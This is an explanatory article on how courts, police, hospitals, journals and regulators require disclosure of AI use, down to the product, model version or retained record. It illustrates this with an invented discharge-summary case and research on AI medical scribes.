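# Disclosing Which AI Model Contributed to Consequential Professional Work

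## What does it mean to disclose which AI model contributed?

AI disclosure means stating that artificial intelligence (AI) helped produce a piece of work. Courts, hospitals, audit regulators, newsrooms, journals and software projects increasingly ask for it, mostly where other people will act on the result. Many of their rules require only a statement that AI was used. A few require the name of the product, and fewer still require the name and version of the model, the trained system that generates the output. Product and model are easy to confuse because one product can run on several models, and a vendor can replace the model without renaming the product.

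### One discharge note, four levels of detail

In this invented case, a 71-year-old woman leaves hospital for a rehabilitation clinic in April 2025 after two weeks of treatment for pneumonia. Her physician presses a button in the hospital's record software, and a drafting product called WardDraft sends the patient's notes to a general-purpose language model, not one built for medicine, which produces a one-page summary. The physician changes two sentences and signs without noticing that two events are in the wrong order. On the ward, the doctors restarted her blood thinner, she bled, and they stopped the drug for good. In the summary, she bled before the doctors restarted the drug, so the clinic gives it to her.

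Real hospitals use software much like this. Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, tested such a tool at the university hospital in Groningen. Epic, which makes the hospital's record software, had built the tool on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers could not switch to another model, and Epic's instructions to the model were a trade secret. Clinicians graded 292 pairs of summaries without knowing which were AI-generated. Both reviewers trusted the AI version in 85.3% of cases and the physicians' version in 95.5%. The invented error also has a real counterpart. Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, studied an earlier Epic tool at NYU Langone in New York, where physicians attributed many of its false statements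 to awkward wording and muddled sequences of events.

The hospital could record the AI's part in the woman's note at four levels of detail:

- A use disclosure is a statement that AI helped, and no more: "AI software helped to draft this summary."
- A tool disclosure names the product: "WardDraft drafted this summary."
- A version disclosure names the model and its exact release: "WardDraft drafted this summary with GPT-4o, version 2024-11-20."
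- A retained record is a file that the hospital keeps and shows only to someone entitled to see it. It might hold the time, the model version, the settings, the ward notes that went in, the draft that came out and the physician's changes.

The levels are independent. A hospital can keep a full record without printing anything about the model on the note, or print the model version on the note without keeping a record.

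Even researchers who study disclosure conflate products, models and versions. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) uses a single category, "model", for disclosure statements in computer science papers that name "ChatGPT", "GPT-4" or "Copilot". ChatGPT and Copilot are products, and GPT-4 is a model without a version. Counting statements in this category gives the share of authors who named a product or model at any level of detail, but not the share who named a version.

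### Product, model, version, alias, configuration

A tool, or product, is the application that the professional uses, such as WardDraft or ChatGPT. A model is the trained system underneath it, such as GPT-4o. The EU AI Act makes the same distinction. Under its *Recital 97*, a model becomes an AI system only when further components, such as a user interface, are added. The European Commission applies this distinction to AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in several steps. An agent typically contains a model, and it counts as a system because it has an interface.

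The distinction between an AI model and an AI system can decide who is at fault. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) cites the case of AlienChat, a Chinese application whose developers a court convicted of producing obscene material. The court blamed the developers rather than the underlying model because components around the model had drawn out the behaviour.

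A product may also use more than one model for a single document. In the New York tool, GPT-3.5 condensed each long ward note, and GPT-4 merged the results into daily summaries. When a record was too long for GPT-4, the tool used GPT-4-32k, a variant that accepts longer inputs. Two or three models could therefore have helped draft a note, depending on the length of the patient's record.

A model version is one fixed release, usually marked by a number or a date. For example, OpenAI lists gpt-4o-2024-08-06 and gpt-4o-2024-11-20 as separate versions of GPT-4o. Writing only "GPT-4o" identifies the model but not the version. Mehri and colleagues did this in an article that otherwise gives the model's settings in detail.

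An alias is a general name that the provider points to one version and can later point to another. Google Cloud moves its auto-updated aliases for Gemini models to the latest stable version. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists four changes to the model behind "chat-latest" between 24 June and 24 November 2026. An alias may not point to the newest release. According to a 2025 thread on OpenAI's user forum, *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, "gpt-4o" pointed to the August 2024 version when the November version already existed. Readers also can't always tell from a name whether it is an alias. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias, while "claude-sonnet-4-6" is permanently tied to one version.

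Configuration is everything besides the model that shapes the output, such as instructions, settings, connected tools and effort level. OpenAI has seven effort settings for its reasoning models, from "none" to "max", though not every model accepts all of them. These choices can greatly affect the quality of the output. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained for six weeks about the quality of its work. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), the company had lowered the default effort from high to medium on 4 March because the interface seemed to freeze while the model worked. On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to be less wordy. Combined with other changes to the instructions, it made the code worse, and the company withdrew it four days later. The models had not changed, so a programmer who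 disclosed only the model version would have written the same line before and after each change.

Some names cover both a model and its configuration. In November 2026 OpenAI released "gpt-6.2-astra-healthcare", which pairs an existing model with surrounding software for clinical questions. Anthropic warns that even a fixed version of a model occasionally behaves slightly differently after changes to the infrastructure around it, such as its safety filters. Van-Lane, Broekgaarden and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Best practices in software citation* that a model's name and version specify less than a citation of archived software does.

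All this assumes that the hospital can find out the model's version, which a vendor may not reveal. A hospital that runs the model itself can more easily find out. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes a European university hospital that installed the model Qwen3-235B on its own premises and connected it to Epic's record software.

### Who can use which detail

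Disclosures have at least three audiences: the reader, the institution that receives the work, and anyone who investigates after something goes wrong. In the invented case, these are the patient, the rehabilitation clinic and, for example, a health inspector.

| | Patient | Rehabilitation clinic | Investigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use disclosure | Can ask whether the physician checked the draft | Can compare AI-drafted notes with the ward's drug chart | Knows to consider AI as a cause |
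| Tool disclosure | Can look up what the vendor has published about WardDraft | Can count errors by product | Can question the vendor and look for other WardDraft notes |
| Version disclosure | Can do little more without expert help | Can compare notes from before and after a change of model | Can look for notes from the same version, including those drafted with other products |
| Retained record | Can do nothing with it unless she has a right to see it | Can ask the hospital to consult it | Can follow the error from the ward notes through the draft to the signed text |

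The patient benefits mostly from learning that AI was used, but even that disclosure can mislead. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) cites an experiment by Niszczota and Conway in which 402 laypeople in the United States trusted a researcher less for delegating part of a project to a language model than for delegating it to a PhD student. They also expected the work to be less accurate. The experiment measured attitudes and did not assess the quality of the work. A bare statement that AI helped may therefore lower a reader's opinion of careful and careless physicians alike.

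Some institutions ask for more. *Generative AI in Publishing* (Yan, Glickman and colleagues, 2026) reports a discussion among journal editors in August 2026. An editor at the medical journal *JAMA* explained that it requires the tool, version, developer, date, purpose and affected content. Glickman, who chaired the discussion, observed that an editor can learn little from a statement that AI was used if the author doesn't say what it was used for. Likewise, whether WardDraft corrected the spelling or reconstructed two weeks of treatment matters more to the clinic's doctors than the version number does. Purpose is a separate item, so a disclosure at any level can include it.

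The investigator is the only person in the case with a clear use for every level of disclosure, and the retained record is the only level that could explain the reversed events. Small and colleagues found that the New York tool often made chronology errors because it fed the models summaries of summaries, since they could not take in a whole record at once. If WardDraft works the same way, the fault lies partly in the product's design, and naming GPT-4o on the note would direct the inspector to the wrong company.

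Such a record has to be made while the work is being done. An audience member at the editors' discussion had consulted many models in about a hundred exchanges for one project, and could no longer say which models or prompts were involved.

### Disclosure and certification

A disclosure says where the text came from. A certification is a signed statement that a human checked it, for example "I have compared this summary with the record and it is correct." A physician can certify a note without mentioning AI, or name the exact model version on a note that nobody has read. In routine use of the Groningen tool, clinicians must review and edit the draft, and this duty to check would be the same whatever label the hospital put on the note.

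Honestly disclosing AI use does not show that the work is good. Minge Xie, one of the editors on the panel, described a submission whose authors had openly used AI to generate the design and the simulation. The submission looked complete but lacked depth. Yan and colleagues make the general point that disclosure alone cannot establish that work is correct.

Forms often combine the two. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) lists publishers' requirements, which include the tool's name, its version "where relevant", the parts of the work that AI affected and an affirmation that the authors are responsible for the content. This affirmation differs from a certification, since an author can accept responsibility for errors without having checked for any. Van-Lane and colleagues describe a voluntary form, the Model Influence Statement, which has fields for each model's name, developer and version and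 ends with a signed certification. It accepts "unknown" as an answer throughout, so an author could vouch for the work without knowing which version contributed.

Readers learn more when the author describes how they checked the AI's output. *How to Craft the Right Language AI Policy For Your Research Group* (Ntampaka et al., 2026) suggests that, besides the tool and its version, a useful statement might cover which outputs the author accepted or rejected, how the author changed them, and how the author verified them. For example, a clinic that read "checked against the drug chart" would know how the author had checked the work, which a signature alone would not show.

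### Writing aid or instrument

WardDraft helped someone to write, but in other work the AI's output is itself the result. Suppose a researcher at the same hospital has GPT-4o go through 10,000 old discharge notes and mark the patients who bled. Those marks are the study's data. Another version of the model might mark different patients, so anyone who wants to repeat the study needs to know the version and configuration, much as they would need to know which laboratory test the researcher used. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors asks authors to describe research uses in the methods section and writing help in the acknowledgments.

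Disclosure needs the most detail when the AI is the object of study. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) identified 18,574 papers that test language models. Among those on reasoning models, which can work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer, only 21.2% of full texts disclosed whether reasoning was on or off. Readers of the rest cannot tell exactly what was tested, even if they know the exact model version.

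The discharge summary fits neither description well. The physician would probably call the software's contribution help with writing, but the software had worked out the order of events, and the clinic treated that order as a finding.

### What naming the model is for

Supporters say naming the model serves three purposes. Courts, regulators and employers could use the name to divide responsibility for an error among the professional, the product's vendor and the model's developer. When a developer reports a fault in one version, institutions could find the work it contributed to and recheck it. With enough disclosures, someone could also notice a model-specific failure, an error that one model or version makes markedly more often than others.

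## What must lawyers and police tell a court about the AI they used?

Judges in the United States began asking lawyers about AI to keep invented cases out of court papers. In 2023 two New York personal injury lawyers filed a brief, written by ChatGPT, that cited cases that did not exist. Some judges responded with standing orders, which apply to every case a judge hears. By February 2024, according to Law360's *Judges And Law Scholars Divided Over AI Standing Orders*, about 2% of the more than 1,600 federal district and magistrate judges had issued orders on AI. Most of these orders allowed AI-generated text as long as the filer disclosed it and certified that it was accurate.

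An invented case can end up in a judge's own ruling. WSB-TV's *Metro Atlanta judges now requiring AI disclaimers* (2026) reports that a Georgia prosecutor used AI to draft a proposed order for the judge and briefs opposing a new trial for Hannah Payne, who had been convicted of murder. The Georgia Supreme Court later found citations to non-existent cases in both the prosecution's filings and the trial court's order. In October 2026 the judges of Cherokee County, near Atlanta, cited the case when they began to require filers to disclose AI use and certify their citations.

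### What judges require

Several judges require filers to name the AI product they used. In Hawaii, Judge Leslie Kobayashi requires anyone who prepares a document with generative AI to disclose "that AI was used and the specific AI tool that was used". The filer must also certify that they have checked whatever the AI drafted. Judge Scott Palk uses the same wording in the *Disclosure and Certification Requirements* of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Oklahoma. Judge Steve Jones of the Northern District of Georgia provides a sentence with a blank for the tool's name, which the filer signs under penalty of perjury. The filer could fill the blank with "ChatGPT" without identifying which model produced the text.

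A tool's name also doesn't show what the tool did. In April 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas introduced a certificate on which filers must explain how they used the tool. Magistrate Judge Gabriel Fuentes in Chicago, by contrast, removed a similar requirement. His June 2023 order, which appears in Grossman, Grimm and Brown's *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?* (2023), required filers to disclose both the tool and "the manner in which it was used". Two months later he required only the tool's name.

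Some judges require filers to identify the passages that AI drafted. In *Cowan v. Board of Immigration Appeals* (2023), Judge James Soto of Arizona ordered filers to submit a separate "Notice of Use of Artificial Intelligence" that names the program and gives the page and line numbers of everything it drafted. Law360's *Judges' AI Orders Keep Trickling In As Fake Citations Persist* reports that Magistrate Judge José Arteaga in Pennsylvania has required filers since May 2025 to identify the AI-generated portions and the tools used. Page and line numbers let a clerk check the riskiest passages first, but a lawyer who has rewritten an AI draft several times may find it hard to supply them.

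Judge Stephen Vaden of the US Court of International Trade also asks lawyers to name the program and identify the passages written with it, but his concern is confidentiality. Companies file confidential business information in his court, and a lawyer who pastes it into a chatbot may hand it to the chatbot's owner. His order of June 2023 therefore requires lawyers to certify that no unauthorised party received confidential information. The product's name is more useful here than the model's, because the same model can run in a public chatbot or a law firm's private system, and only the product's name shows which company received the text.

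Other judges require lawyers to disclose only that they used AI. Judge Michael Baylson in Philadelphia asks whether AI was "used in any way in the preparation of the filing", as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Another Federal Judge Issues a Standing Order*. Read literally, this covers much more than generative AI. UNC Law Library's *Judicial Guidance on the Use of GenAI in Court* (2026) points out that the legal databases Lexis and Westlaw have used AI for decades, for instance to order search results, so lawyers may be using AI without knowing it. Judge Vernon Broderick in Manhattan limits his rule to generative AI. Filers must disclose any use of it in preparing a document and, if it drafted any of the text, certify that they have independently verified those parts.

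Broderick had already seen that disclosing AI use does little if nobody checks the output. In *Perez v. Evans*, which the law firm Ropes & Gray summarises in its tracker of court orders on AI, a man without a lawyer stated seventeen times in one filing that he was using ChatGPT, but the filing contained invented citations and quotations. Broderick declined to punish him, partly because he had been open about using ChatGPT. Broderick's rule took effect a month later, in October 2025.

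Other courts require filers to verify their filings but not to disclose AI use. The Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court in Denver, posted a rule in November 2026 requiring filers to certify that a human has verified every authority and quotation they cite. Henderson (2026) reports in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* that, from the start of 2027, the court can strike a document that breaks the rule or dismiss the appeal. Connecticut's state judges adopted a similar duty in June 2026. According to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*, filers there must independently verify citations, legal authorities and evidence produced by generative AI, and those who don't may lose the case.

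New York's state courts explicitly do not require lawyers to disclose AI use. Their Part 161, in force since 1 June 2026, permits AI and requires lawyers to make sure that their papers contain no fabricated material. Individual judges may still set their own rules, according to the New York State Bar Association's *Effective June 1, 2026, The New York State Unified Court System* (2026), so whether a lawyer must disclose may depend on the judge. The courts published a guide for attorneys on 26 October. According to the summary in The Professions Cloud's *New York Courts' AI Guide for Attorneys* (2026), lawyers don't have to disclose AI use but must verify every citation and document that they did so. A Taiwanese news report, 何's *紐約州法院祭AI指引 律師提交文件須防「幻覺」* (2026), adds that the guide recommends checking AI output against databases such as Westlaw. A lawyer who follows the guide would then have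 a record of how they checked a brief, but might have no record of which AI product drafted it.

Magistrate Judge Peter Kang in San Francisco requires lawyers to label any document that AI helped to draft, under the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Standing Order for Civil Cases Before Magistrate Judge Peter H. Kang* (2023). They must also be able to show the court, if it asks, which parts the AI drafted, and he suggests keeping all prompts as proof of compliance. The label is a use disclosure, and the order does not require lawyers to name the tools, although Michelle Yeary, a lawyer who surveyed such orders in April 2026, describes it as doing so.

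No American court appears to require filers to disclose the model version. None of the nearly fifty orders, rules and proposals from May 2023 to April 2024 does, and neither do the newer ones from Jones, Arteaga, Broderick and the Eastern District of Texas. A state court in West Texas came closest in June 2023, when it observed that the abilities of AI systems depend on "the application, version, and specific underlying technology used". But it required filers to certify only that a Texas lawyer had checked the output and that they accepted responsibility for failing to comply.

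### Can a court compel disclosure?

The plaintiff in *Hessert v. Street Dog Coalition*, a federal case in Colorado, asked Judge Nina Wang to withdraw her standing order on AI. The order appears to require every filing to carry a certification about the "use, or non-use" of generative AI, signed by everyone who helped draft it. Hessert argued that the order compelled him to speak, in violation of the First Amendment. He also argued that it violated his rights to due process and equal protection, encroached on work product (material that a party or its lawyer prepares for a lawsuit), and amounted to legislating from the bench.

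Wang rejected all of these arguments in April 2026 in a single sentence, which said they "are without merit" and gave no reasons. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Constitutional Problem with Compelling AI Disclosures in Court Filings* (2026) offers reasons to reject the free-speech argument. Courts already make lawyers certify the length of their briefs and disclose who paid for certain filings, and such rules generally don't face First Amendment scrutiny. An order to express a viewpoint, such as a requirement to include the Pledge of Allegiance in every brief, might be treated differently.

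The ruling offers little support for stricter disclosure requirements. Wang was ruling on her own order, which doesn't require naming the product, let alone the version. Still, the free-speech argument looks weak however much detail a court requires, because "GPT-4o, version 2024-11-20" is a plain fact about a brief, just as its word count is.

The work-product doctrine is a more serious objection, and its strength depends on what the court asks to see. The doctrine generally keeps a lawyer's preparatory material from the other side, and it most strongly protects the lawyer's thinking about the case. A model's name and version reveal none of that thinking, but prompts can reveal a lot of it. For example, a lawyer who asks a chatbot to find the weakest point in a client's alibi has written down a doubt that the opponent would want to see.

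Courts have ruled both for and against protecting litigants' ChatGPT conversations from disclosure. *An Overview of GenAI Issues in the Courtroom* discusses a ruling that protected the conversations of a litigant without a lawyer, which no other court had done. In August 2025 a New York judge ordered a plaintiff to hand over an entire ChatGPT transcript, according to Ropes & Gray. The rulings are easier to reconcile than they seem, because the New York plaintiff had already used an excerpt from the transcript to question a witness, and the other side said that the article summarised in the excerpt did not exist.

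Maura Grossman, a law professor, told Law360 that lawyers who have to save every prompt are likely to object that this infringes on work product and to stop using AI. Her concern seems to apply more to records that a lawyer must hand over than to records kept on file unless a judge asks for them. But a lawyer can't be sure that a judge won't ask, and opponents have good reason to push for the records. Yeary advises lawyers to read the other side's certifications carefully, because they offer a way to attack its filings. A lawyer who expects such attacks has a motive to disclose as little as the order allows.

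### Does Rule 11 already cover the harm?

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a court paper vouches, after reasonable inquiry, that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports the legal claims, and that the facts have evidence behind them or are likely to. A judge can punish a breach without finding bad faith. In *Support Community Inc. v. MPH International LLC* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California repeated that the test is an "objective standard of reasonable inquiry". A lawyer who cites an invented case has therefore already broken the rule, whether the case came from ChatGPT, a trainee or the lawyer.

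Many lawyers think special AI orders are unnecessary. In November 2023 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed requiring filers to certify either that they had not used AI or that a human had reviewed its output. Lawyers objected that they were already responsible for accuracy, and the court dropped the plan in June 2024, according to UNC Law Library. The New York courts' advisory committee on AI took the same view of disclosure, preferring to rely on a certification "implicit in the act of signing the paper", according to Bloomberg Law's *NY Court System Proposes Permissive AI Policy for Attorneys* (2026).

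Paul Grimm, a retired federal judge, told Law360 that lawyers are also more likely to make mistakes when they appear before many judges, each with their own order. He and Grossman would prefer one rule for each district.

Judges who issue the orders reply that Rule 11 hasn't been enough of a warning. Kang said that lawyers kept saying they didn't know AI could invent cases, and that he saw his order as a way to educate them. Judge Gene Pratter in Pennsylvania wanted to remind lawyers to put "their own skin in the game". Judges impose Rule 11 sanctions after someone has found the fake case, but some of the AI orders let a judge strike a filing simply because the certificate is missing. Yeary welcomes this shift because she thinks modest fines have failed to stop the problem.

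This is a decent argument for certification, and perhaps for disclosing AI use as a reminder to check. It gives little reason to disclose the product's name and none to disclose the version, because looking up a citation and finding no such case proves the error, whatever software produced it.

It is hard to say whether the orders have reduced the number of invented citations. In 2025 Law360 reported that lawyers were still filing them after dozens of federal judges had issued orders. Damien Charlotin, a French data consultant who keeps a worldwide database of such cases, found that invented citations became less common in 2026, according to Henderson. Charlotin credits better models and greater awareness that AI invents things. Standing orders may have raised that awareness, but so may news of lawyers' fines.

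Rulings on invented citations seldom establish which tool was involved. Ropes & Gray summarise fifteen such cases from May to November 2025, nearly all in New York, and only three of the summaries give any name for the tool. One is *Perez*. In another, a lawyer said that a clerk had written the brief with the help of "Google". In the third, a lawyer said he had used "West Law" with the support of "Google Co-Pilot", although Copilot is a Microsoft product. Lawyers in a fourth case first denied using unvetted AI and then admitted to using a tool that the summary calls unidentified. None of the fifteen summaries gives a model version, so they would be nearly useless for working out which models invent the most cases.

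### When AI helps to produce evidence

Evidence such as an expert's analysis of a recording is harder to check than a citation, because nobody can look it up in a database and a different AI model might have produced a different analysis. This may be why courts in New South Wales, Australia, ask which version of the model was used.

Preston's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (Gen AI)* (2025), a practice note by the chief judge of the state's Land and Environment Court, allows lawyers to draft written arguments with AI without naming it, as long as they verify in the text that every authority exists, is accurate and is relevant. They can't rely on AI alone for that check. Witness statements, however, must contain a declaration that AI did not generate their content.

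An expert witness needs the court's permission to use AI in preparing a report, and the application must identify the program and its version. In the finished report, the expert must disclose which parts involved AI and again identify "the Gen AI program, (and version)". The expert must also attach a record of how they used the program, such as the prompts, default values and variables, unless the court waives this because the record is too long or unnecessary. The note's examples are experts who use AI to analyse sound or video, search very large data sets or run statistics. In section 1's terms, these experts use AI as an instrument, and the attached record covers much of the configuration as well as the version.

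However, an expert could arguably comply by giving the version number of an app without identifying the model inside it, because the note's list of "programs" mixes products such as ChatGPT with Llama, which is a family of models. The state's Supreme Court has a note with the same version requirement, and the Local Court of New South Wales' *Practice Note* (2026) extended it to that court in January 2026. The rules may change, as Wolters Kluwer's *Civil litigation practice and Gen AI* (2025) reports that Chief Justice Andrew Bell put the Supreme Court's note under review in November 2025.

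Police reports are also hard for outsiders to check. Some officers now use software that drafts a report from body camera audio, and prosecutors may rely on that report when deciding whether to charge someone. California's SB 524, in force since January 2026, requires police reports written wholly or partly by AI to include a statement disclosing this and the name of every AI program used. The officer must sign to verify that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true. The agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report. It must also keep an audit trail showing at least who used the AI and which video or audio footage the software used.

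California requires a tool disclosure, a certification and a retained record from police, which is more than almost any American judge requires of a lawyer. The difference makes sense because an officer is a potential witness, and the defence may have no other written account of the arrest. A lawyer argues from sources that the other side can read, and the lawyer's drafts are work product.

Suppose a report states that a driver agreed to a search, and the driver denies it. If the statement is in the first draft but the driver never agrees in the footage, the software probably made it up and the officer missed it. If the statement is missing from the first draft, someone added it later, and the defence can ask the officer why. Neither check requires the model's name. The model's version would become useful if the police learned that one release often invented consent and wanted to find the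 other reports it had drafted. SB 524 does not require the audit trail to include the version, so the agency would have to hope that the vendor had recorded it.

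## What must a medical record say about the AI that drafted it?

Doctors use software similar to the police's. An ambient scribe listens to a medical visit and drafts the clinical note, which the clinician edits and signs. *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System* (Togunwa and Platt, 2026) cites one large American practice group that produced more than 2.5 million notes with a scribe within a year of introducing it. Other doctors rely on such notes to treat patients. Yet the main American and British rules don't require clinicians to name the model in the note, and California's disclosure law doesn't require any mention of AI once a clinician has reviewed the text.

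### From the microphone to the signature

*From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026) describes a chain of stages, each using only the previous stage's output. The chain begins with the microphone of a phone, tablet or laptop, so a sign that nobody mentions aloud, such as a swollen ankle, never enters it. Some products store a recording, while others process the sound as it arrives.

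Next, a speech-recognition model turns the sound into a transcript, choosing the most likely wording where the audio is unclear. The software also has to work out who said what. If it records a doctor's question as the patient's statement, the note can be false even when every word is right. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, interviewed 30 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine. Some had seen a draft attribute a spouse's transplant history to the patient, or include someone else's chemotherapy order, which a nurse had come in to discuss.

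A language model then writes the draft from the transcript and instructions about the format. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (Tan, Rafi and colleagues, 2026) studied Note Buddy, a scribe that Singapore General Hospital built for itself. The paper identifies the language model as GPT-4o but doesn't give its version. Each clinician in the study used their own preset instructions, so two doctors could run the same model in different configurations.

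In Singapore, clinicians copied the draft into the record by hand, and pasted text carries no information about the model. At Stanford's emergency department, Microsoft's scribe DAX Copilot fills four sections of the note directly in Epic's record software, according to *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*. Another section records that the clinician told the patient about the scribe and reviewed the draft. This amounts to a use disclosure and a certification, but neither identifies the model.

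| Step | What someone could record about the AI | Who is likely to have it |
|---|---|---|
| Audio | App version and device | The vendor |
| Transcript | Speech-recognition model and version | The vendor |
| Draft | Language model, version and instructions | The vendor, or a hospital that built its own scribe |
| Edits | Differences between the draft and the final note | The hospital, if it keeps the draft |
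| Signature | Statement that a clinician reviewed the draft | Anyone who can read the note |

A full version disclosure for a scribe would therefore name at least two models, and the clinician who signs may know neither.

### What the rules require

Since January 2025, California's AB 3030 has applied to hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to produce messages to patients about their health. These messages must include a disclaimer that generative AI produced them and instructions for reaching a human. The disclaimer must appear at the top of a letter or email and throughout an online chat. The law exempts appointment reminders, bills and any message that a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed.

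That exemption covers nearly everything an ambient scribe writes. The note goes into the record rather than to the patient, and if the patient later reads it online, a clinician has already signed it. A clinic would need the disclaimer if it let the software send patients visit summaries that nobody had checked.

California thus lets a doctor's review replace disclosure, but not a police officer's review. There is a reasonable case for the medical rule, since patients would soon ignore a disclaimer that appeared on every message, and a clinic that wants to avoid the disclaimer has a reason to check what it sends. But AB 3030 does not require the clinic to keep any proof of the review, and Kuhn warns that a fluent draft can discourage reviewers from looking closely enough to catch its errors. At most, the law produces a disclosure that AI was used. It does not require the clinic to name the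 product or the model, or to keep a record.

Federal rules came closer to requiring information about the model, though not in the note. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs the certification programme for health-record software. Under its HTI-1 rule, certified software that offered a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to show users 31 "source attributes" from January 2025. ONC called these the AI model card. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists what they covered, including who built and funded the tool, its known risks, its training data, and the plans for monitoring it.

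Most scribes probably never needed the card. The duty applied to predictive decision support supplied as part of certified software, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* (Wolfe and Welsh, 2026) describes scribes as drafting notes without producing diagnoses or treatment recommendations. Togunwa and Platt complain that generative documentation tools have no clear labelling requirements. Even where the card applied, it gave hospital staff a general description of the tool but did not identify which version had produced a particular result.

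ONC is now abolishing the model card. Its proposed rule, HTI-5, would have removed 34 of the 60 certification criteria. The final version of 26 October 2026 removes only 14, but the model card requirement still ends on 28 December. ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration and the federal nondiscrimination rule. Most commenters had opposed the change. Some pointed out that the people who actually read the cards were the hospital staff who buy software and check its safety.

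Those commenters seem to have the better argument, because a description of training data is very useful to a committee deciding whether to buy the tool but of little use to a doctor on a night shift. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their contracts and to demand them again with every model update. For a scribe, a contract like that could give the hospital notice that the model had changed, which HTI-1 never did.

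British guidance also places most of the work on the organisation that buys the scribe. Kinross, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *The ACPGBI AI taskforce report*, surveyed 122 members of the association of colorectal surgeons in Britain and Ireland in the spring of 2025, and 86.1% saw the lack of regulatory guidance as a barrier to AI in surgery. NHS England published guidance on ambient scribes in late April, shortly after the survey closed. Hospitals and practices must assess a scribe's clinical safety and its handling of personal data, and establish whether it counts as a medical device, which is likely if it summarises with generative AI. Clinicians remain responsible for checking the output. The organisation holds the paperwork, which is mostly about the tool and serves mainly to show that it was fit to buy. A doctor who later reads a patient's note would not learn from it which model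 version wrote the draft.

### Where a version number could go

A hospital that wanted to record the model could use an existing format. HL7, which sets data standards for health software, publishes FHIR, a standard for exchanging records between systems. FHIR has an entry type called Provenance, which describes where another entry came from. It points to the note, gives the time, and lists the people and software that took part, with their roles. It can also point to the note's sources, such as a stored transcript.

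Software that took part has its own entry, called a Device, with fields for the maker, name and version. The version field can repeat, so an AI scribe's entry could list the versions of the product, the speech-recognition model and the language model. The Provenance entry would name the doctor as the person who verified the text. These details would be kept in the record but not disclosed to a patient reading the note unless the hospital chose to display them.

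Any information about the AI that drafted a medical record is optional. The provenance data that certified American software must be able to exchange are mainly the time of an entry and the organisation behind it, which a hospital can supply without mentioning AI. HL7 has been developing *AI Transparency on FHIR*, a guide to marking data that AI helped to produce and identifying the system involved. There seems to be no published count of hospitals that record an AI scribe's model in this way.

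The main obstacle is probably getting the information, since only the vendor can fill in the version field. The Singapore hospital had built its own scribe and knew the model, but the scribe had no connection to the record system, so it couldn't send the details. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the text of the final HTI-5 rule, describes the cuts as preparation for future requirements based on FHIR. Those requirements could include a duty to record the model, if ONC wanted one.

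### Does it matter which scribe drafted the note?

In a crossover trial that Wolfe and Welsh review, 20 emergency physicians set out to use two AI scribes, DAX Copilot and Abridge, one after the other, and 18 completed both phases. DAX scored 39 on a modified version of a standard note-quality scale, and Abridge scored 36.5 (p = 0.011, so chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large). Because the same physicians used both products, differences between physicians cannot easily explain the gap. The physicians also felt that DAX saved them a little more work.

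The two products had the same median usability score, 73.5. Physicians were more satisfied with DAX, but that difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the order in which the physicians had tried the products. So the trial, which involved a small group at one academic hospital, supports a modest difference in note quality. It can't show whether the difference came from the speech recognition, the language model or the instructions, because each product bundles all three.

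Another study compared Abridge with human scribes over 710 visits to a single emergency department, 426 with the software and 284 with a person. The AI notes were similar in quality to the scribes' notes for adults but worse for children (p = 0.02). Physicians treating adults spent 4.3 minutes in the notes section with the software, compared with 1.8 minutes with a human scribe, and wrote more of the text themselves. This extra work may partly explain why the adult notes were similar in quality. Disclosing that AI was used, even without naming the model, has some value here, because a paediatrician who knows that software drafted an emergency note has a reason to read it more carefully.

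In the largest head-to-head trial, researchers randomly assigned 238 physicians to use one of two AI scribes, DAX Copilot or Nabla, or to keep their usual methods. Nabla's users spent 9.5% less time in notes than the physicians without a scribe, while DAX's users showed no clear difference. But DAX reduced physicians' task load, according to *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation*, and both products improved their well-being. The researchers identify the products as DAX Copilot v2.0 and Nabla v1.5, but a reader can't tell from these version numbers which models the tools were running.

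Many studies do not report results for a named AI scribe, so a hospital choosing between scribes can learn little from them. Among those that Wolfe and Welsh review, one from the Veterans Health Administration calls its two scribes "A" and "B". Another, covering 1,565 physicians, describes the technology only as one of two commercial tools. A third pooled the results from DAX and Abridge at Irvine and could not separate them by vendor.

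The strongest evidence about models, rather than products, concerns transcription. Researchers in New York ran recordings of home nursing visits with 35 patients through four speech-recognition systems. The best, a general-purpose system from Amazon, had a median word error rate of 39%, and the worst, Wave2Vec, had 91%. Amazon's system did much worse for Black patients (50%) than for White patients (33%). The study did not test finished scribes, which may use better speech models and may correct some mistakes with a language model. Still, it suggests that a disclosure naming only the language model could leave out the component that matters most, especially for patients whose speech the software transcribes badly.

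### What disappears with the audio and the draft
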